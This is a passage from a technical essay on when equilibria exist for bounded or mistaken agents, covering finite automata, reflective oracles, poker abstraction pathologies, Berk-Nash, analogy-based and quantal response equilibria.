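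Neyman's result also covers players with more than enough states to count the rounds. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* restates the bounds: for any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and each player's number of states lies between the k-th root of T and Tᵏ, there is an equilibrium in which each player's average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff from constant cooperation. For example, take k = 3 and a million rounds. If that is long enough for the theorem to apply, the players may have anywhere from 100 to 10¹⁸ states, and each earns an average of at least 2⅔ per round in this equilibrium. Players with 10¹⁸ states would normally count the rounds and defect at the end. In this equilibrium they can't, because they need their states to follow a long, irregular sequence of moves that keeps the other player cooperating.

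Neyman's later paper, *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, extends the result to other two-player games. The extension requires a limit on only one player, whose number of states must grow more slowly than exponentially with the length of the game.

The cap has no effect once both players have exponentially many states in the number of rounds. In a game of T rounds, there are 2ᵀ − 1 possible records of the opponent's earlier moves, including the empty record before the first round. An automaton with one state for each record can carry out any strategy, so the players again defect throughout in every equilibrium. Such an automaton needs 1,048,575 states for 20 rounds and about 10³⁰ for 100. Constant defection is also an equilibrium under every smaller cap, so a cap makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

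### Matching pennies between automata

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins if both coins show the same side, and otherwise the dodger wins. The winner receives 1 and the loser nothing. In the only equilibrium of a single round, each player chooses heads with probability 1/2.

When automata play this game repeatedly, a large one can learn to predict a small one. It lists all the small automata that fit the opponent's moves so far and bases its prediction on one of them. Every wrong prediction shortens the list, so after finitely many mistakes it wins every round. Elchanan Ben-Porath proved that when the smaller player has n states, the larger one can do this if it has n states for each strategy that an n-state automaton can carry out. Neyman showed that far fewer states are enough if the larger player guesses at random. With somewhat more than 2ⁿ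 states, it wins almost every round when n is large. But Ben-Porath also proved that the advantage vanishes if the larger player's number of states grows more slowly than exponentially in n.

The smaller player can protect itself by tossing n coins before play and repeating the results forever. If it tosses 1,000 coins and its opponent has 1,000 states, the opponent has at most about a two-in-a-million chance of winning more than 60% of rounds in the long run, by a standard bound on sums of coin tosses.

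If the players may use automata of any finite size, this protection fails and the game has no equilibrium. For any mixture of automata a player uses, some larger automaton beats it nearly all the time. Both players have such a reply, as in the game of naming numbers, so an equilibrium would require both to win nearly all the time, which is impossible.

### Players that commit to one sequence

Li and Deng (2025), in *Will AI Trade?*, argue that AI agents can fail to reach an equilibrium in matching pennies even when their computing power is limited. The title refers to a theorem that rational traders with the same prior beliefs have no reason to trade on private information. They interpret an equilibrium as a market without trade, and the lack of one as continuing trade.

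In Li and Deng's model, each player commits in advance to an infinite sequence of actions that eventually repeats, and neither can react to the other. The payoff is the long-run average. A player's rationality level is the length of the repeating part. Li and Deng first require each player to use exactly this length.

Suppose the matcher repeats the pattern heads, tails and the dodger repeats heads, tails, tails. Over six rounds, each action in the matcher's pattern meets each action in the dodger's pattern once, so the sequences behave like independent mixtures and each player wins half the time. The dodger cannot do better, but the matcher could gain 1/6 by always playing tails, which would win two thirds of the time. Longer patterns can make this possible gain arbitrarily small.

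If both patterns have the same length, however, they line up the same way every time, so either player could choose a pattern that wins every round. One of the players wins at most half the rounds and could therefore gain at least 1/2 by switching to such a pattern. Li and Deng prove a general version for two players whose levels grow without limit while the relative difference between them shrinks to zero. Such players can approach an equilibrium in every finite two-player game if and only if, from some stage on, their levels always differ.

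Li and Deng then let players use patterns of any length up to their level. They prove that in matching pennies, some player can now always gain at least 1/3.

- This player could adopt the other's pattern length and win every round, which gains 1 − a.
- The other player wins 1 − a of the rounds. By reversing all its moves it would win a, which gains 2a − 1.

If a is at most 2/3, the first gain is at least 1/3, and otherwise the second gain is more than 1/3.

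Li and Deng's theorem concerns existence, although they write of players failing to converge. The players fix their sequences at the start, so they do not learn or adjust. The bound holds for every pair of sequences at every level, so no equilibrium exists for players who each commit to a single sequence. As in rock-paper-scissors without randomisation, this is because the strategy set contains no mixed strategies.

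If the players can draw their sequences at random, an equilibrium exists at every level. The moves before the repeating part do not affect the long-run average, and there are finitely many repeating parts up to any given length, so Nash's theorem applies. In one equilibrium, each player tosses a coin once to choose between always playing heads and always playing tails. Each then wins with probability 1/2, whatever sequence the other chooses. These patterns have length 1, so even the weakest player can use them.

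Li and Deng defend their restriction by arguing that a program with finite memory and pseudo-random numbers must eventually repeat itself. This is true once the program has its seed, the number it uses to generate all the others. But if the seed comes from a random source, the program has drawn its sequence at random, and the theorem no longer applies.

### Programs that predict each other

A large automaton can predict a smaller one, but two equally powerful programs that try to predict each other get stuck in a loop. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates this with matching pennies. Suppose both players are programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. The matcher runs the dodger's code to predict its move, but that code begins by running the matcher's code. This runs the dodger's code again, and the simulations continue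 forever without either program choosing an action.

A better method of prediction would not help if the programs were deterministic. Suppose the matcher is going to play heads. The dodger predicts this and plays tails, but then the matcher predicts tails and plays tails, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming the matcher plays tails leads to the same contradiction.

It would not help either to give the programs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program will eventually stop. A program with the oracle could predict ordinary programs but not, in general, other programs that use the oracle.

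### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues resolve the circularity with another imaginary device, a reflective oracle. It answers questions of the form "Does program M output 1 with a probability greater than p?", where M may itself consult the oracle. For programs that always stop and output 0 or 1, the rules are:

- If the probability is greater than p, the answer is yes.
- If the probability is less than p, the answer is no.
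- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probabilities.

The last rule avoids a version of the liar paradox. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then do the opposite. If the oracle always said yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always said no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rule allows random answers in that case.

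A player can use the oracle to choose between two actions, provided its payoffs lie between 0 and 1. It writes a comparison program that outputs 1 with probability

(1 + payoff from heads − payoff from tails)/2,

using expected payoffs. This is greater than 1/2 exactly when heads is better. The player asks the oracle whether the probability exceeds 1/2, then plays heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. To work out the payoffs, the comparison program has to run the opponent. But the opponent only asks the oracle one question and acts on the answer, so it always stops and there is no infinite loop.

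In matching pennies, let g and h be the probabilities with which the matcher and the dodger play heads. The matcher earns h from heads and 1 − h from tails, so its comparison program outputs 1 with probability h. The dodger's comparison program outputs 1 with probability 1 − g. If h were greater than 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes to the matcher, so g would be 1. The dodger's program would then never output 1, so the dodger would always play tails, making h equal to 0, a contradiction. If h were less than 1/2, g would be 0 and h would have to be 1, which is also a contradiction. So h must be 1/2, and similarly g must be 1/2. All the randomness in the players' choices comes from the oracle's random answers.

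Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this holds for every finite game in which each player moves once and the payoffs are rational numbers. The players' behaviour is a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle satisfies the rules on their questions. Every equilibrium of such a game also corresponds to some reflective oracle. In Bach or Stravinsky, both players choose Bach with one oracle and Stravinsky with another, so the choice of oracle determines which equilibrium they play.

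The proof that reflective oracles exist resembles Nash's first proof. An oracle is a list giving the probability of a yes to each possible question. Fallenstein and colleagues combine this with a second list, which gives each program's probability of outputting 1. They map each pair of lists to the set of pairs that follow from it. When the question is whether a program's probability of outputting 1 exceeds p, the new chance of a yes must be 1 if that probability in the original pair is above p and 0 if it is below p, but can be anything from 0 to 1 if it equals p. The new program probabilities come from running each computation for one more step.

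These sets are convex and the map has a closed graph, so an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem gives a fixed point, which is a pair of lists that belongs to the set the map assigns to it. The proof requires that the oracle can randomise in borderline cases. If it had to give a definite answer, the only permitted probabilities would be 0 and 1, and the set would not be convex.

For a finite set of questions, Nash's theorem is enough to prove that the oracle's answers exist. Suppose there are n questions, each about a program that consults the oracle at most B times and only on questions in the set. Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game with n(2B + 1) players, each with two actions, whose equilibria give the oracle's answers. The program in the liar paradox needs a three-player game. Reflective oracles therefore make mutual prediction consistent, but this assumes that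 someone has already solved a problem equivalent to finding an equilibrium.

### Learning to predict the other players

The players in matching pennies had each other's source code. Players who do not know each other's strategies have to learn them from experience. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that such learning can lead to an approximate equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule and always plays a best response to them. The result requires the players' beliefs to contain a grain of truth, meaning they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

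This condition is hard to meet, because a best response to beliefs about some class of strategies often lies outside that class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example where the best response stays inside the class. The game is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each strategy in the class cooperates until a certain round or until the opponent defects, then defects forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies its opponent uses, one of them is a best response. This is no longer true if tit for tat is added to the class.

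Leike and colleagues' solution is the class of all strategies that programs can compute with a reflective oracle, which includes every strategy an ordinary program can compute. A program with the oracle can also compute a player's beliefs, which are a weighted average over the class. The player can then find its best action by using the oracle to compare expected payoffs, as in matching pennies, so its best response also belongs to the class. Leike and colleagues also show that in any computable game, even one with infinitely many moves, the players have strategies in this class that are best responses to each other.

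Players who also have to learn the rules of the game may never reach an equilibrium, even if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. In one matching pennies example, the matcher keeps repeating heads, heads, tails while the dodger always plays heads, so the matcher wins two thirds of the rounds. Either player could win every round by changing its own sequence. But each is almost certain that any change would mean earning nothing forever, so neither tries one or discovers its mistake.

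Thompson sampling solves this problem by making the players explore. Each player occasionally draws a possible environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were certain that this environment is the true one. If all players do this, then for any ε above zero, the probability that a given player could gain more than ε by switching strategies tends to zero over time.

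*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) completes the proof for the case that Kalai and Lehrer studied, in which the players know the game and do not explore. The 2016 paper stated this result without fully proving it. In repeated matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up choosing heads about half the time, although they are not explicitly designed to randomise.

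This seems to conflict with a result by Dean Foster and Peyton Young. They added small random amounts to the payoffs, so that two actions almost never have exactly the same value. Rational players then do not randomise, and in matching pennies they cannot predict each other correctly while playing best responses. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, which rules out changing the payoffs by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can make the values of two actions exactly equal. Their equilibrium therefore depends on exact ties, which the players' own estimates would be unlikely to produce without the oracle.

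No computer can run these agents exactly, because they rely on a reflective oracle, which no program can compute. Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converge to the right answers, but the program can never determine how close its current guess is.

Their method searches through partial oracles. At stage k, it tries answers to the first k questions, with probabilities rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. It tests the answers by running the programs for k steps, and backtracks when it finds an inconsistency. At stage 10, when the programs have run for only ten steps, there are more than 10³⁰ possible sets of answers. The search need not visit all of them, but the proof gives no useful limit on how long it takes.

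Wyeth and colleagues also find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle. With different oracles, one player in Bach or Stravinsky might expect both to choose Bach while the other expects both to choose Stravinsky. They suggest a shared oracle may be more plausible for parts of a single agent or members of a common culture.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles for agents that predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. Such agents need not end up in a Nash equilibrium. Suppose two identical copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma once, with the payoffs used above. Each takes its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, so it compares 3 for joint cooperation with −3 for joint defection, and cooperates. But either copy would earn 5 by defecting alone, so joint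 cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to itself.

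## Agents that plan in a simplified or mistaken model

Practical programs plan in cruder models than a player with a reflective oracle, which has an exact model of its opponents. A poker program may treat similar hands as identical because the full game is too large to solve, and a pricing program may assume that demand is linear when it is not. Such models usually have an equilibrium, but it may not be an equilibrium of the game the agents are really playing.

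### Solving a smaller game

An abstraction is a smaller model of a game that treats different situations or actions as the same. Programs use one in three steps.

1. Shrink the game. The designer merges information sets, so that a player must act the same way in all the situations of a group, or removes some of the actions, or does both.
2. Solve the smaller game. An algorithm computes an equilibrium of it, at least approximately.
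3. Play the solution in the full game. The program uses the same probabilities in every situation of a group, a step that *Abstraction Agent* (2026) calls lifting. If the opponent takes an action that the model lacks, the program translates it into a similar one. For example, it may treat a bet of five chips as a bet of four.

If the smaller game is finite and its players have perfect recall, it has an equilibrium in behavioural strategies. Some abstractions make players forget, and the resulting game may have no such equilibrium, as in the penalty shoot-out. Even when the smaller game has an equilibrium, a player in the full game may gain by deviating from it, either by using an action the model left out or by acting differently in two situations the model merged.

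The full game may not have an equilibrium even when the simplified model does. In one such game, two players each name a number and the higher number wins. A model that includes only the numbers up to 1,000 has an equilibrium in which both players name 1,000, but the full game has none.

In a two-player zero-sum game, researchers measure a strategy's quality by its exploitability, which is the value of the game to the player minus the payoff the strategy guarantees. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

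### A finer model can have a worse solution

*Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) showed that a more detailed model can give a more exploitable strategy, contrary to what designers had long assumed. The table shows the row player's payoffs in a small zero-sum game that the paper used to illustrate why.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
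| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

If the row player chooses B with probability p, its expected payoff is 7 against a, 2 + 8p against b, 8 − 3p against c and 6p against d. The lowest of these four payoffs is greatest at p = 8/9, where c and d both give 5⅓, which is the value of the game.

Now suppose the row player plans in a model that leaves out some of the column player's actions.

| Column actions in the model | Row player's solution | Guaranteed payoff in the full game | Exploitability |
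|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | Any p from 5/8 to 1 | 3.75 to 5.33 | 0 to 1.58 |
| a, b, c | p = 6/11 | 3.27 | 2.06 |
| a, b, c, d | p = 8/9 | 5.33 | 0 |

Adding action c to the first model produces a solution that is worse than any solution of the original model. Action c hurts the row player more under B than under A, so the row player shifts towards A. But A earns nothing against action d, which the model still lacks.

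Giving the row player more actions in the model can also leave it worse off. In a model with only B and c, the row player must choose B, which guarantees it 5 in the full game. If the model also includes A, the row player always chooses A, because A earns 8 against c. In the full game, the column player can respond with d, which leaves the row player with 0.

Waugh and colleagues proved that refining a player's own options never lowers the payoff its solution guarantees, provided the model includes all of the opponent's options. The solution then maximises the payoff the player can guarantee in the real game, and adding strategies cannot lower that maximum. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (2025) uses the same argument for finer groupings of private signals such as poker hands, again with the opponent's strategy set held fixed. Including all of the opponent's options is hard in practice,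 because a game in which even one player has all its options is usually too large to solve.

Waugh and colleagues tested whether such failures occur in a more natural game, Leduc hold'em, a form of poker played with two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player gets one private card, and a shared card appears after the first round of betting. The game is small enough for exact calculation. The table shows the exploitability of one player's strategy, in thousandths of a small bet per hand, for different ways of modelling what each player sees. In the coarser views, players notice only whether the shared card matches their own.

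| Player's view of its own card | Opponent sees everything | Opponent tells J, Q and K apart | Opponent confuses J and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees everything | 0 | 491.0 | 348.9 |
| Tells J, Q and K apart | 55.2 | 359.9 | 401.3 |
| Confuses J and Q | 69.0 | 274.1 | 272.2 |

In the first column, where the model gives the opponent full information, more detail reduces the solution's maximum loss, as the theorem requires. In the other columns, more detail often increases it. For example, the solution loses up to 272.2 when both players in the model cannot tell jacks from queens, but up to 359.9 when both can tell all three cards apart.

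A game can have several equilibria, so the solver might have found a bad one. Waugh and colleagues therefore computed the least exploitable equilibrium of each model. For the finer model, it still loses 357.7, so choosing a better equilibrium would not have solved the problem. The choice matters much more in other cases. When the player sees everything and the modelled opponent confuses queens with kings, the solver's equilibrium loses 345.7 and the best one loses 232.9. A player that ignores its own card until the shared card appears, but plans against a fully informed opponent, still does better, losing 219.3.

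Removing bets from the model had similar effects. In a no-limit version of the game with 12 chips per player, a model in which players could only bet all their chips gave an exploitability of 238.0. Adding a bet equal to the pot raised it to 373.3.

### How exploitable were the poker programs?

Leduc hold'em has six cards, while the poker programs of the 2010s competed at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which can have more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Lisý and Bowling (2016) explain in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* that the best programs grouped hands by their strength and their potential to improve, allowed only a few bet sizes, and solved the resulting game approximately. Finding an exact best response to such a program took too much computation, so researchers could compare programs only by having them play each other.

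Lisý and Bowling instead built a simple exploiter called Local Best Response. It has access to the program's strategy, and after each of the program's actions it uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the 1,326 hands the program might hold. It then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, assuming that the program either folds at once or both players check or call until the end. The exploiter plays by the rules, so it cannot win more on average than a best response, and its average winnings are a lower bound on the most an opponent can win.

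The table shows those winnings per hand, in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets). The exploiter raised only in the last two rounds because it tends to bet too much too early.

| Program | Exploiter only folds or calls | It can also bet the pot or all its chips | It can use 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
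| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Program without card abstraction | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |

A player that folds every hand loses 750. Each of the four competition programs could lose more than four times as much, although Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 competition. The top three programs in that competition finished within 24 of each other, so close results between programs with similar abstractions did not show how exploitable they were. Slumbot also beat Act1 in direct play but lost more to the exploiter.

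Most of the loss came from grouping hands. The two Hyperborean programs had the pot-sized and all-in bets in their models, so they never had to translate a bet, and they still lost about 4,000. The last program in the table kept every card distinct but used only these two bet sizes, in a game with smaller stacks. A full best response limited to the same bets won only 90 from it. With 56 bet sizes, the exploiter won 2,403, because the program had to translate most bets into sizes in its model. In the first two columns, the exploiter lost money to this program even though a better opponent could beat it, which shows how weak a lower bound can be.

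### Search during play and learned abstractions

These measurements come from older programs. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), abstraction was long the leading method for large games with hidden information. Lisý and Bowling concluded that getting close to an equilibrium of no-limit hold'em would take a substantially different approach.

Some poker programs search during play, using the actual cards and bets to solve the part of the game just ahead instead of looking up a stored answer for a group of similar hands. Two such programs beat professional players at two-player no-limit hold'em, DeepStack in late 2016 and Libratus in January 2017. Search reduces the need to translate an opponent's bet into one from the simplified game, because the program can include the real bet in the problem it solves. But a program that cannot search to the end of the game must estimate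 the value of the positions where it stops, and it still considers only some of the possible bets. Its plan is therefore still a solution of a simplified game, though one that fits the current position much better than a stored answer does.

A system called LAMIR learns an abstraction of a game from experience, then searches in it during play. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) reports how exploitable LAMIR is in small games, including a five-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel. When the researchers allowed a large enough abstraction, with a size limit of 30 in Goofspiel, solving the learned game was enough to produce a strategy that suited the original game well. When the abstraction was poor, LAMIR's estimates of later positions could make up for some of the mistakes the abstraction would have caused later in the game.

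*Abstraction Agent* also groups private hands before solving the game, and evaluates each grouping with an exact best response in the full game. Newer systems therefore still use abstraction, but researchers now test its results outside the simplified model when possible. An exact test is possible only in games small enough to search completely, so low exploitability in Goofspiel does not establish low exploitability in a much larger game.

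### Bounds on the loss

Some abstractions lose nothing. Before any shared cards appear in Texas hold'em, for example, a pair of aces is worth the same whatever its suits, so a program can merge all such pairs. Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm solved a smaller poker game with 3.1 billion nodes by merging only equivalent situations. Large games do not have enough equivalent situations for this method to make them solvable.

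In games with one move, the loss from leaving out actions is easy to bound. Suppose that for every omitted action, the model keeps a substitute that is at most δ worse, whatever the other players do. An equilibrium of the model is then an approximate equilibrium of the full game, in which no player can gain more than δ by switching actions. This is because switching to the substitute brings no gain, and the omitted action earns at most δ more than the substitute.

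In Waugh and colleagues' small game, the best substitute for d is b. With b, the column player loses 2 more than with d if the row player chooses A, and 4 more if the row player chooses B, so δ is 4. In the model with a, b and c, the column player expects to lose 70/11, or about 6.36. If it switched to d, it would lose only 36/11, or about 3.27. This gain of 3.09 is within the bound, but the bound is too loose to be very useful.

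Games with several moves need stronger conditions, especially if the abstraction makes players forget what they knew earlier. Čermák and colleagues describe a condition, found by earlier researchers, under which a standard algorithm for games with perfect recall still finds an approximate equilibrium. A designer may merge two decision points if the players' histories there are similar and the possible endings can be paired so that their payoffs differ by a bounded amount. Kroer and Sandholm (2014), in *Extensive-Form Game Imperfect-Recall Abstractions With Bounds*, also derive limits on the loss from such abstractions. Čermák and colleagues regard the earlier conditions as rather strict. They are most informative when merged situations have nearly the same payoffs. Poker hands of similar strength may have very different payoffs, since one may win the whole pot where the other loses it.

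### Fitting a wrong model to the evidence

A poker program's designer knows the true rules and simplifies them on purpose, but an agent may also have a wrong model without knowing it. More data will not fix this if none of the models the agent considers is true. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) defines an equilibrium for such agents. Each player has a set of possible models of the consequences of their actions. The players' strategies are a Berk-Nash equilibrium if every player has a belief that meets two conditions.

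- The player's strategy is a best response given that belief.
- The belief gives positive probability only to the models in the player's set that best fit what the player observes when everyone uses these strategies.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures fit. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between each outcome's true probability and the probability the model gave it. Outcomes count in proportion to how often the player takes the action that leads to them, so the player learns little about actions it rarely takes.

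Esponda and Pouzo's example has a single player, a monopolist that has no costs and can charge 2 or 10. It sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high price. It believes that average sales are a − b × price, where a is between 33 and 40 and b is between 3 and 3.5. The line that fits average sales at both prices has a = 42 and b = 4, both outside those ranges. If sales are normally distributed around their average, the best model is the one with the smallest average squared error.

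| | Sales at 2 | Sales at 10 | Revenue at 2 | Revenue at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 34 | 2 | 68 | 20 |
| Belief after always charging 2 (a = 40, b = 3) | 34 | 10 | 68 | 100 |
| A belief after always charging 10 (a = 37, b = 3.5) | 30 | 2 | 60 | 20 |
| Equilibrium belief (a = 40, b = 10/3) | 33.3 | 6.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

A monopolist that always charges 2 comes to believe that 10 would earn more. If it always charges 10, several demand lines fit the data equally well, but all of them imply that 2 would earn more. The monopolist therefore can't settle on either price. In the only Berk-Nash equilibrium, it charges 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 with probability 1/36, and comes to believe that both prices earn the same. A single decision-maker with correct beliefs never needs to randomise, but this monopolist does because its belief depends on the prices it charges.

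The monopolist has little reason to doubt its model, because its average revenue of 68 × 35/36 + 20 × 1/36 ≈ 66.7 is exactly what it expects. It overestimates sales at the high price and underestimates them at the low one, and the two errors cancel out in its average revenue. It could earn more, 68, by always charging 2.

### Why a Berk-Nash equilibrium exists

Esponda and Pouzo proved that a Berk-Nash equilibrium exists in every finite game where each player's set of models meets three conditions. The set must be compact, the predicted probabilities must vary continuously across it, and arbitrarily close to each model there must be models in the set that give positive probability to every outcome that can occur.

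Nash's proof does not carry over directly, because the set of best responses may not be convex. Suppose two models fit equally well. Action A earns 3 under the first model and 0 under the second, action B earns 0 under the first and 3 under the second, and action C earns 2 under both. A is a best response if the player is sure of the first model, and B is a best response if the player is sure of the second. But a coin toss between A and B is not a best response under any belief about the models. A and B are equally good only if the player gives each model a probability of 1/2, and then both have an expected payoff of 1.5, while C earns 2.

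The proof gets round this by looking for a fixed point among beliefs.

1. Add a small random amount to the payoff of each action. Each belief then leads to a single strategy, which varies continuously with the belief.
2. Map each list of beliefs to the strategies it leads to, and those strategies to the models that fit best. The beliefs that give all their probability to these models form a convex set.
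3. Apply a general version of Kakutani's theorem, which gives a list of beliefs that the resulting evidence supports.
4. Let the random amounts shrink to zero. The equilibria have a limit point, which is an equilibrium of the original game.

Step 3 needs the map to have a closed graph, and this is where the third condition on the models matters. In Esponda and Pouzo's counterexample, an agent chooses between A and B, which succeed with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4. It considers only two models. The first gives success probabilities of 0 for A and 3/4 for B, and under this model A is the better choice. The second gives 1/4 for both, and under this model B is better. (The payoffs need not reward success.)

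If the agent ever plays A, it will sometimes succeed, which the first model rules out. The second model then fits best, so the agent should always play B. But if it always plays B, the first model fits perfectly, so it should play A. There is therefore no equilibrium. The second model fits best for any positive probability of A, but the best fit jumps to the first model when that probability reaches zero. Adding models that give A a small positive chance of success would meet the condition.

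### Learning only averages

*Analogy-based expectation equilibrium* (Jehiel, 2005) studies players that understand their own situation but have only a coarse picture of how others behave. Each player groups the other players' decision points into analogy classes and learns the average behaviour in each class, with more weight on decision points that are reached more often. In an analogy-based expectation equilibrium, every player best-responds as if others followed the class average at every decision point in the class, and the averages are correct.

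Suppose two delivery robots are equally likely to meet in a north corridor or a south corridor. A robot gives way by moving left in the north corridor and right in the south corridor. If both give way, each earns 3. If only one does, it earns 2 and the other earns 4. If neither does, both earn 0. The robots know which corridor they are in, but their data on other robots show only how often those robots move left or right across both corridors combined.

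If all robots always give way, the data are half left and half right. A robot in the north corridor therefore expects 2.5 from giving way and 2 from pushing ahead, so it gives way. The same holds in the south corridor, so this is an analogy-based equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because the other robot always gives way, so pushing ahead would earn 4 instead of 3. The example follows the pattern of one that Jehiel (2026) uses in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* to show that the two concepts differ.

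A robot that kept its own records would soon detect that giving way earns 3 rather than 2.5. Jehiel's main interpretation avoids this problem by assuming that each player plays only once and relies on pooled data about earlier players. The model would suit software that starts each task without a memory of the last one better than it would suit a program that learns as it goes.

Jehiel proved that an equilibrium of this kind exists in every game with finitely many types of player, actions and stages. If nobody ever reaches the situations in some class, there is no behaviour to average, so the proof first requires players to take every action with at least some small probability. The averages vary continuously with the strategies, and Kakutani's theorem gives an equilibrium. The minimum probabilities then shrink to zero, and because the strategy sets are compact, the equilibria have a limit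 point. Players remember their own moves in Jehiel's model, so the coarse grouping affects what they expect of others but does not force them to act the same way in every situation in a class, whereas state aliasing in a stochastic game would.

Esponda and Pouzo showed that analogy-based equilibria of simultaneous-move games are Berk-Nash equilibria in which players wrongly believe that others act the same way in every situation within a class.

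### Noisy responses

The players in these two concepts have wrong beliefs but respond to them perfectly. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, make the opposite assumption. Their players have correct beliefs about each other but sometimes choose a worse action, and they do so less often the more it would cost them. In the most common version, a player chooses each action with a probability proportional to

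exp(λ × expected payoff),

where λ measures precision. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows it comes closer to a best response. A quantal response equilibrium is a set of mixed strategies that reproduce themselves when every player responds to the others in this way.

A noisy response changes smoothly with the opponent's strategy, whereas a best response can jump from one action to another after a tiny change. The noisy responses therefore form a continuous function from the set of mixed strategies into itself. By Brouwer's theorem, this function has a fixed point in every finite game, and that point is an equilibrium in noisy responses. The proof does not use the set of best responses, so that set need not be convex.

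In the earlier Hawk and Dove game, a player whose opponent plays Dove with probability q earns 1 − 3q more from Dove than from Hawk. If both players use the same strategy, q must equal 1/(1 + exp(−λ(1 − 3q))).

| Precision λ | Probability of Dove | Most that a player could gain by switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.429 | 0.123 |
| 10 | 0.353 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 0.336 | 0.002 |

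As λ grows, the probability approaches 1/3, its value in the mixed Nash equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that the limits of these equilibria are always Nash equilibria, and that in almost every game the method selects just one. With two actions per player, no player can gain more than about 0.28/λ by switching strategies, so the players are close to a Nash equilibrium when λ is large but finite.

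This result covers players that respond with whole strategies. Suppose instead that the shooter in the penalty shoot-out makes a separate noisy response at each of her two choices. Everyone mixing evenly is then an equilibrium for every λ, and is also the limit as the noise disappears. That limit is a multiselves equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, so noise does not remove the problem that forgetting causes.

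### Existence by asking less of the players

One objection to all these concepts is that they secure existence by weakening the definition of equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium guarantees that no player can do better by changing only its own strategy, while a Berk-Nash or analogy-based equilibrium guarantees only that no player believes it can. Suppose each robot earns 1 if both give way, 100 if exactly one does and nothing if neither does. If each expects the other to give way half the time, giving way still looks slightly better, at 50.5 against 50. Both robots therefore always give way and earn 1, when either could earn 100 by pushing ahead. An opponent with a better model could exploit such players, and the existence theorems don't limit how much they could lose.

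Esponda and Pouzo defend Berk-Nash equilibrium as a description of where learning can end. They study players with slightly random payoffs who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose what seems best for the current round. If the behaviour of such players settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium. A developer can therefore use the concept to predict what agents with a particular mistaken model will do if their behaviour settles down, but it may not settle down, and the prediction doesn't imply that they should act that way. If the true model is among those a player considers and the evidence is enough to identify it, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

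Another objection is that a flexible enough concept fits any behaviour. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that, in any finite game where players move once, any set of fully mixed strategies is a quantal response equilibrium under some pattern of noise. This holds even if the noise averages zero and is independent across actions. Suppose one action pays 1 and another pays 2. If the noise adds 2 to the first payoff 90% of the time and subtracts 18 the rest of the time, it averages zero, yet the player chooses the worse action 90% of the time.

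Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, reply that applications nearly always assume noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every action. With two actions, the player must then choose the better one at least half the time, so observations can contradict the theory. Haile and colleagues accept that this assumption has testable consequences, but point out that any such test is partly a test of the assumption.

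Some evidence suggests that the weaker equilibrium concepts describe people better. In the centipede game, two players take turns either taking the larger share of a growing sum or passing. In every Nash equilibrium the first player takes immediately, but Goeree and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of people do so in laboratory experiments. Quantal response equilibrium can explain the passing by noise in players' choices, and *Analogy-based expectation equilibrium* (2005) shows that players who learn only their opponents' average behavior may pass for many rounds. Because both explanations work, there is reason to measure an agent's noise or its model of others separately before using either to predict its play.

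Jehiel acknowledges that nearly all applications of the analogy-based concept take the players' groupings as given. If players instead choose groupings that minimise their prediction errors, then in some games any grouping stops being the best one as soon as players act on it. In those games, an equilibrium exists only if players can randomise over groupings.

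## How large the failure is, and whether an equilibrium can be found

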